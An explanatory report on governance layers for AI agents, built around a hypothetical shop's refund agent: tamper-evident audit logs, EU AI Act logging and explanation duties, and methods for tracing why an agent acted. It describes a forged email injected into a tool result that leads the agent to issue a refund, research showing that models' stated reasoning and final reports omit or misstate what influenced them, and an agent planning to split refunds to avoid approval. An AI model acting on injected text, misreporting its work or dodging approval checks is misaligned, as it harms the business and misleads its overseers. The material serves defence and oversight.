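If someone changes "deny" to "allow" in the second entry, an auditor who recomputes its hash gets, say, e5f7 instead of a94b. If that person also replaces the stored hash, it no longer matches the third entry, which still contains a94b as the previous hash.

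Deleting the third entry leaves no such trace, because the first two entries still match each other and the log looks like one that ended earlier. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could also change the second entry and recompute every hash after it. To detect either change, the shop has to keep the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as with an outside auditor. If the auditor holds 30d2 and the log now ends in a94b, at least one entry is missing. This protects only the entries made before the last hash was sent, so if the shop sends the hash every hour, an intruder can still remove up to an hour of new entries.

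The chain detects a change but can't restore the original text, so the shop also needs a backup of the log. The chain also can't reveal an action that was never logged. Tallam makes tamper-evident records one of the four main parts of the five-plane architecture, citing an old security principle that a system that can't prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. In Tallam's tests of the decision code, tampering was detectable as designed and the evidence could be reconstructed in every trial. A company that installs such a log still needs someone to hold the latest hash and check the log against it.

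### An allowed action may not have happened

The audit log in Microsoft's toolkit records what the agent attempted and whether the layer allowed it. Microsoft acknowledges that, in a version before 4.0, the toolkit doesn't check whether the action succeeded. In its example, an agent calls a web service that reports success but returns out-of-date data. The log entry reads "action allowed, executed", although the agent didn't get what it needed. Microsoft suggests that developers check results in their own code, and it was planning to add an outcome (succeeded, failed or unknown) to each entry.

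The shop can do this now by adding a second log entry for each refund. The first entry, which the shop writes before calling the payment company, contains the verdict. The second refers to the first and contains the payment company's reference number, or the status "unknown" if no reply came. Without the second entry, if a customer complains that the $80 never arrived, the shop might answer that the log shows the refund as allowed, which proves only that the layer permitted it.

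### Complete logs and private ones

Replay works best when the shop saves everything, but much of that is personal data. By default, ACS telemetry leaves out tool arguments, model output, secrets and personal data, as well as the results from any models or classifiers that supplied evidence. The remaining fields include the verdict, the reason code, the policy's identifier and how long the check took. These are enough to chart refusals, but an auditor couldn't replay the $1,200 refund from them because they omit the amount and the order's balance. Microsoft's May draft instead requires the context in every entry. It also requires the engine to log the original context after an error, so personal data can end up in error logs that more people read.

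The shop can keep a redacted log for engineers and store the full snapshots separately, where only auditors can open them. It can also record only the data its rules use. The record for order 5102 contains amounts, dates, and staff and order numbers, but not the customer's name, address or messages, because no rule used them. An order number can still identify a customer to anyone with access to the order database. A rule that uses a model to rate complaints makes the log harder to replay and also more sensitive, because the customer's own words are an input.

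Deleting personal data can break a hash chain, since the chain fails its check if an entry is removed from the middle. The usual solution is to store the personal data separately and put only its hash in the chain. Hashing the data together with a random number prevents anyone from finding the data by guessing. The shop can then delete the data and the random number, and the chain will still pass its check, but an auditor can no longer replay a verdict that depended on the deleted data.

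### The EU AI Act's duties on logs and explanations

The EU AI Act sets duties for providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and for deployers, who use one in their work. Its logging rules apply only to high-risk systems, and a shop's refund agent probably isn't one. The relevant part of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers public benefits, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the shop let its agent assess whether a customer could pay for the coffee machine in instalments, that would probably count as credit scoring.

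| Article | Who | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | December 2, 2027 (Annex III uses); August 2, 2028 (Annex I products) |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, monitor the system and inform people | The same dates |
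| 86 | Deployer | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect | August 2, 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the general starting date, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives as August 2, 2026. White & Case also says the delay is limited to Chapter III.

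Article 86's practical effect before December 2027 is less clear. Its rights apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the Chapter III rules start to apply, unless the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption's literal wording covers the whole Act, including Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A deployer that makes such decisions today would be unwise to rely on the postponement or the exemption without legal advice.

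According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article does not prescribe a decision record, and it lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified a match. The record for order 5102 would help with monitoring, but it omits the model version, so nobody could use it to tell that the provider had replaced the model.

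*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is an interpretation of the law, not a requirement in its text. The shop's record does have a gap of this kind, since it contains the time of manager-07's approval but not what the manager had on the screen.

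Deployers have duties beyond keeping the log. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that those policies cover the AI systems concerned, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. For oversight, IAPP would expect evidence of the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers a review and how cases are escalated, only some of which an approver field supplies.

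*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc takes this last condition to mean that the explanation rights in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, come first.

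Suppose a customer asks to pay for the coffee machine in instalments. A scoring model rates them 540, a rule requires 600, and the layer refuses the offer. The decision record is good evidence of the AI system's role, because it shows that a model supplied the score, a rule compared it with the minimum, and nobody reviewed the result. It also contains the smallest change that would reverse the refusal, a score of 600, but the customer can't act on that.

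The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual*, which the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center wrote for Austria's social ministry, points out that Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions for complying. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. By that standard, the customer would need to know what lowered the score, such as a missed payment that they could show was the bank's mistake. The layer received only the score of 540, so the shop would have to get the reasons for it from whoever runs the scoring model.

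## Explaining why the agent proposed the action

The shop has to ask whoever runs the scoring model to explain the score of 540. It has a similar problem explaining the refunds its own support agent proposes, because they come from a language model that runs on another company's servers.

Suppose a customer writes that the toaster from order 4630 browns unevenly and asks for advice. The agent looks up the order, and the result includes an email, apparently from the manufacturer, with instructions for sellers to refund the full $90 for this model immediately. The agent proposes the refund. The layer allows it because the amount is under $100, the toaster arrived nine days ago and the money goes to the right card. A week later, staff learn that the manufacturer never sent the email, and they want to know whether it caused the refund.

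### What a layer outside the model can observe

A layer in the agent's loop can save the text that went into the model and the tool call that came out. Depending on the provider, it may also receive some of the model's stated reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, as it stood in November 2026, the shop's model, Claude Sonnet 5, returns an empty reasoning field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning by default. The shop sends the encrypted copy back with the next request but can't read it. The shop can request a summary written by a different model, but no setting returns the raw reasoning.

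Other methods require access to a model's internal activity. *MCAIR* (2026), for instance, uses internal representations to catch agents that report a task as complete when it isn't. A company that runs an open model on its own machines could try this, but a governance layer that has to work with any framework, and with models it reaches only through a provider's interface, usually can't. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed *AttriGuard* for that situation, in which the defender has only the model's inputs and outputs.

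### How far to trust stated reasoning

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested whether models mention what influenced them. Twelve open models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, each paired with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. Young kept the 10,506 cases in which the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested, then searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

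| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning was far more informative than the answer, but in about one case in eight neither contained any sign of the hint. The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Young could read the raw reasoning of all twelve models, whereas the shop would get a summary, which might leave out more. An earlier Anthropic study, which Young cites, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 also often left out such hints, acknowledging some types in as few as 25% of cases.

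These percentages depend on the method. A keyword search misses paraphrases, and it counts hints that the model mentioned but then ignored. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without any hint. Young reports that changing the classification method alone can shift the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can be accurate but incomplete, which is some reassurance about the models' honesty but little help to the shop, because the omitted influence may be the forged email.

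Reasoning can also fail to support the decision that follows it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and write down their estimates, the rule they were applying and their decision. Claude Haiku 4.5's action differed from its declared decision in only 0.7% of cases, but in one run 13.9% of its declared decisions contradicted its own rule and numbers. In one hand it put its chance of winning at 42%, restated a rule that required raising if that chance was above about 22%, and then called. The shop could ask its agent for a similar structured statement. If the agent wrote "limit 30 days, delivered 45 days ago, decision: refund", ordinary code could detect the contradiction.

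The summary an agent writes when it finishes is the weakest evidence of why it proposed an action. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. A summary referred to about one action in eleven. The omissions may not be deceptive, since a summary should be short and the method matched each claim to at most one action. A model used to check the claims missed many that were unsupported. In a sample of 99 claims, a person judged 63 to be unsupported by the log, and the model accepted 37 of those.

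Stated reasoning may also be getting less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, including how much their reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, partly because they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

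The agent's reasoning is still worth collecting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of monitoring imperfect, like every other method of oversight, and recommends using it alongside the others. In Young's experiment, the reasoning contained words related to the hint in nearly 88% of cases. If the agent's summary includes "the manufacturer has authorised refunds", staff know which email to examine. A summary that mentions only a faulty toaster is much less informative, because the email may still have influenced the agent. The shop should store this text as carefully as customer messages, since it can contain the same private details.

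### Tracing each argument to its source

Staff can also start from the tool call and work out where each argument came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends recording the tool the agent selected, the values it passed, the result and whatever later used that result. For the toaster refund, a search of the earlier text would give this:

| Argument | Value | Earlier text containing it |
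|---|---|---|
| `order` | 4630 | Customer's message; order record |
| `amount` | 90 | Order record; the forged email |

The amount appears in two places, and the search can't determine which one the model used. It would find no source for a value the model calculated, such as a half refund of $45. The shop can avoid both problems by making `issue_refund` accept a reference, such as "total of order 4630", instead of a number. The shop's software would then fill in the amount and log its source. This kind of tracing identifies the record or message behind a value, whereas labels that travel with the data restrict where information may go.

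Even a perfect trace does not show why the agent proposed the refund. Both arguments could come from the order record while the decision to pay a refund at all came from the email. *PROVISO* (2026) therefore asks a model whether the trusted request supports each important argument of a proposed action, and whether untrusted text introduced the action itself. The toaster refund would fail the second test, because the customer only asked for advice. But *PROVISO* treats the user's request as the source of authority, so the refund would pass if the customer lied about a broken toaster and asked for the money. The shop would still need its own rules about who may authorise a refund.

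### Replaying the decision with one item removed

A more direct test is to remove the email and run the agent again. Staff restore the conversation as it stood just before the agent proposed the refund. They run the model 20 times with the email and 20 times without it, using stand-in tools so that no money moves. Suppose the agent proposes the refund in 17 of the runs with the email and in 1 of the runs without it.

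That is a difference of 80 percentage points. The true rates are uncertain with so few runs, but the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 64% to 95% with the email and 1% to 24% without it. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In this conversation, the email made the refund much more likely.

Staff still have to judge whether the email should have influenced the agent, because the result doesn't show that the email was forged or that the refund was wrong. If a customer had sent a genuine complaint about a cracked kettle, removing it would also stop the agent from proposing a refund, as it should. The test also describes how the model tends to behave, so it can't prove what happened in the original run. Without the email, the agent still proposed the refund once in 20 times.

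The 20 runs with nothing removed are essential because a model can respond differently to identical text. Staff who compared the original refund with a single new run might mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the removal. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which changes an action instead of a message, includes the same safeguard. It first checks that the restored tools return exactly what they returned before, then runs five continuations from the agent's original action, as a placebo, and five from the changed action.

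Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reruns an agent's steps to find the one where it went wrong. In one example, a support agent issues a refund after reading a planted instruction, having made the decision one step before the refund call. Such a step is hard to find by reading the transcript, and on a benchmark that Shah cites, the best automated judges picked the right one only about 14% of the time. Rerunning from an early step also gives the agent a fresh attempt at every later one, which makes harmless early steps look important. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a fresh attempt still changes the outcome.

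The number of runs needed limits how often a company can do this. Testing one item took 40 runs. Testing ten items separately would take 220, with 20 for the baseline where nothing is removed and 20 for each item. This is reasonable for investigating a disputed refund but far too slow before every tool call. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes ErrorProbe, which needs fewer tests because it works backwards from the visible fault and tests only the steps that led to it.

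Live defences use a reduced version. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) removes one piece of the conversation at a time, but only when the agent proposes a sensitive action. A defence by He and colleagues reruns the model once for each step with tool calls. It rewrites the outside text instead of deleting it, keeping the facts and weakening anything that sounds like an order, so that "you should send the report" becomes a statement that the text recommends sending it. If the agent no longer proposes an equivalent call, the layer blocks the original one. In tests with older models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, this stopped every standard attack, reduced completed tasks by about 3% and roughly doubled the number of tokens. Attackers who knew the defence and could keep adjusting their text succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5.

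Providers may restrict replay as well. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and on several other recent models for accounts created since August 31, 2026, the service returns an error if a developer edits text that came before a saved piece of reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people were using such edits to extract the reasoning and train other models on it. A developer can choose to have the affected reasoning dropped. In that case staff should drop it from both sets of runs, or they will be testing two changes at once. (The rule doesn't cover the shop's Sonnet 5.)

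### When two inputs carry the same message

Removing one item at a time can clear the real cause. Suppose a colleague had believed the email and copied its instruction into a note on the order. Staff might then get these results:

| Left in the conversation | Refunds proposed |
|---|---|
| Email and note | 17 of 20 |
| Email only | 16 of 20 |
| Note only | 16 of 20 |
| Neither | 1 of 20 |

Removing either the email or the note alone lowers the number of refunds by one. Someone who ran only those two tests would conclude that neither mattered, although together they account for 16 of the 17 refunds. The opposite error occurs when two items work only in combination, because removing either one stops the refund and so each appears to be the whole cause.

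The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, handles both cases by averaging each item's contribution over the orders in which the items could be added. The email raises the count from 1 to 16 if it is added first, and from 16 to 17 if it is added after the note, so its average contribution is 8. The note's average is also 8, and the two add up to the full difference of 16. Shah tested the method on an artificial case in which two steps caused a failure only together, and it gave them almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. However, the number of combinations doubles with each item. Ten items have 1,024 combinations, which would take 20,480 runs at 20 runs per combination, so Shah samples them at random.

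The email can also influence the agent through the agent's own earlier messages. If the agent had already written "the manufacturer has authorised this refund", deleting the email would leave that sentence in place, and the agent might still go ahead with the refund because of it. Kim and colleagues hide the agent's earlier reasoning for this reason. Staff investigating the toaster refund could do the same, or restart the agent from the point just before it read the email.

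### Declaring a plan in advance

The shop could have the agent declare its plan before acting, instead of reconstructing its reasons afterwards. For the cracked kettle, the plan might be to read order 4417, refund $80 and email the customer. The layer saves the plan and compares each tool call with it. Microsoft's documentation for a version of its toolkit before 4.0 lists this as a feature under development, with the policy engine checking the plan before the agent starts.

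Agents often depart from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave each of three open models a plan it had written and let it work freely. A rule-based program then checked whether the agent had carried out the declared steps in order, ignoring extra steps in between. Depending on the model and the type of task, agents did so in 12% to 68% of runs. They followed longer plans less often. On one set of web-browsing tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 39% of plans with four or five steps but only 10% of those with eight to ten.

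Many departures from the plan are sensible. If the order record shows that the kettle was never delivered, the agent should drop its plan for a refund, so a layer that blocked every change would stop a lot of legitimate work. The shop could let the agent read whatever the rules permit, and require a revised plan only when the agent proposes an undeclared action that changes something. In the toaster case, a plan made from the customer's message alone would have covered reading the order and sending advice, so the refund would have stood out, but a plan made after the agent had read the email might have included the refund from the start.

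The layer should use its own log for the comparison, not the agent's final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents strayed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than what they had done.

### Whether an explanation should change the verdict

One argument for considering the agent's explanation is that the layer often lacks context. Anthropic accepts this limitation in Claude Code's automated reviewer, which receives neither the agent's explanations nor its tool results. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a search or made it up. An explanation from the agent could indicate which. In the shop, a refund that seems unjustified may be based on a detail in the order history that no rule checks.

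However, the explanation comes from the agent, which the layer is supposed to check, and an agent misled by the forged email would repeat the email's claim as fact. He et al. warn that an attacker can exploit such explanations directly. Anthropic found that its reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it received the agent's messages and tool results.

The stronger position is to treat the explanation like a rating from a model acting as judge, and let it make a verdict stricter but never looser. If the agent's reasoning includes a plan to split a $1,200 refund into smaller ones to avoid approval, the layer should escalate even though each refund is within the limit. If the agent instead claims that a manager approved the refund, the layer should look for the signed approval rather than rely on the claim. The layer should use the explanation to decide what to check, and base its verdict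 on what it finds. This preserves much of the benefit that supporters of explanations want, except in cases where the supporting fact exists only in the agent's account, which should go to a person.

Using the reasoning only to make checks stricter still needs care. Wang found that a simple text search put the rate of contradictions between models' reasoning and their actions at 22% to 26%. The true rate was under 2%, because the search had counted options that the models mentioned and then rejected. A rule that searched for "avoid approval" would also catch an agent that considered the idea and dismissed it. If the shop later trained a model to get fewer refusals, the model could learn to omit the incriminating sentence. Korbak and colleagues call this source of evidence fragile and urge developers to consider how their choices affect it. The shop should therefore use the reasoning to send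 cases to staff and keep it out of any training.
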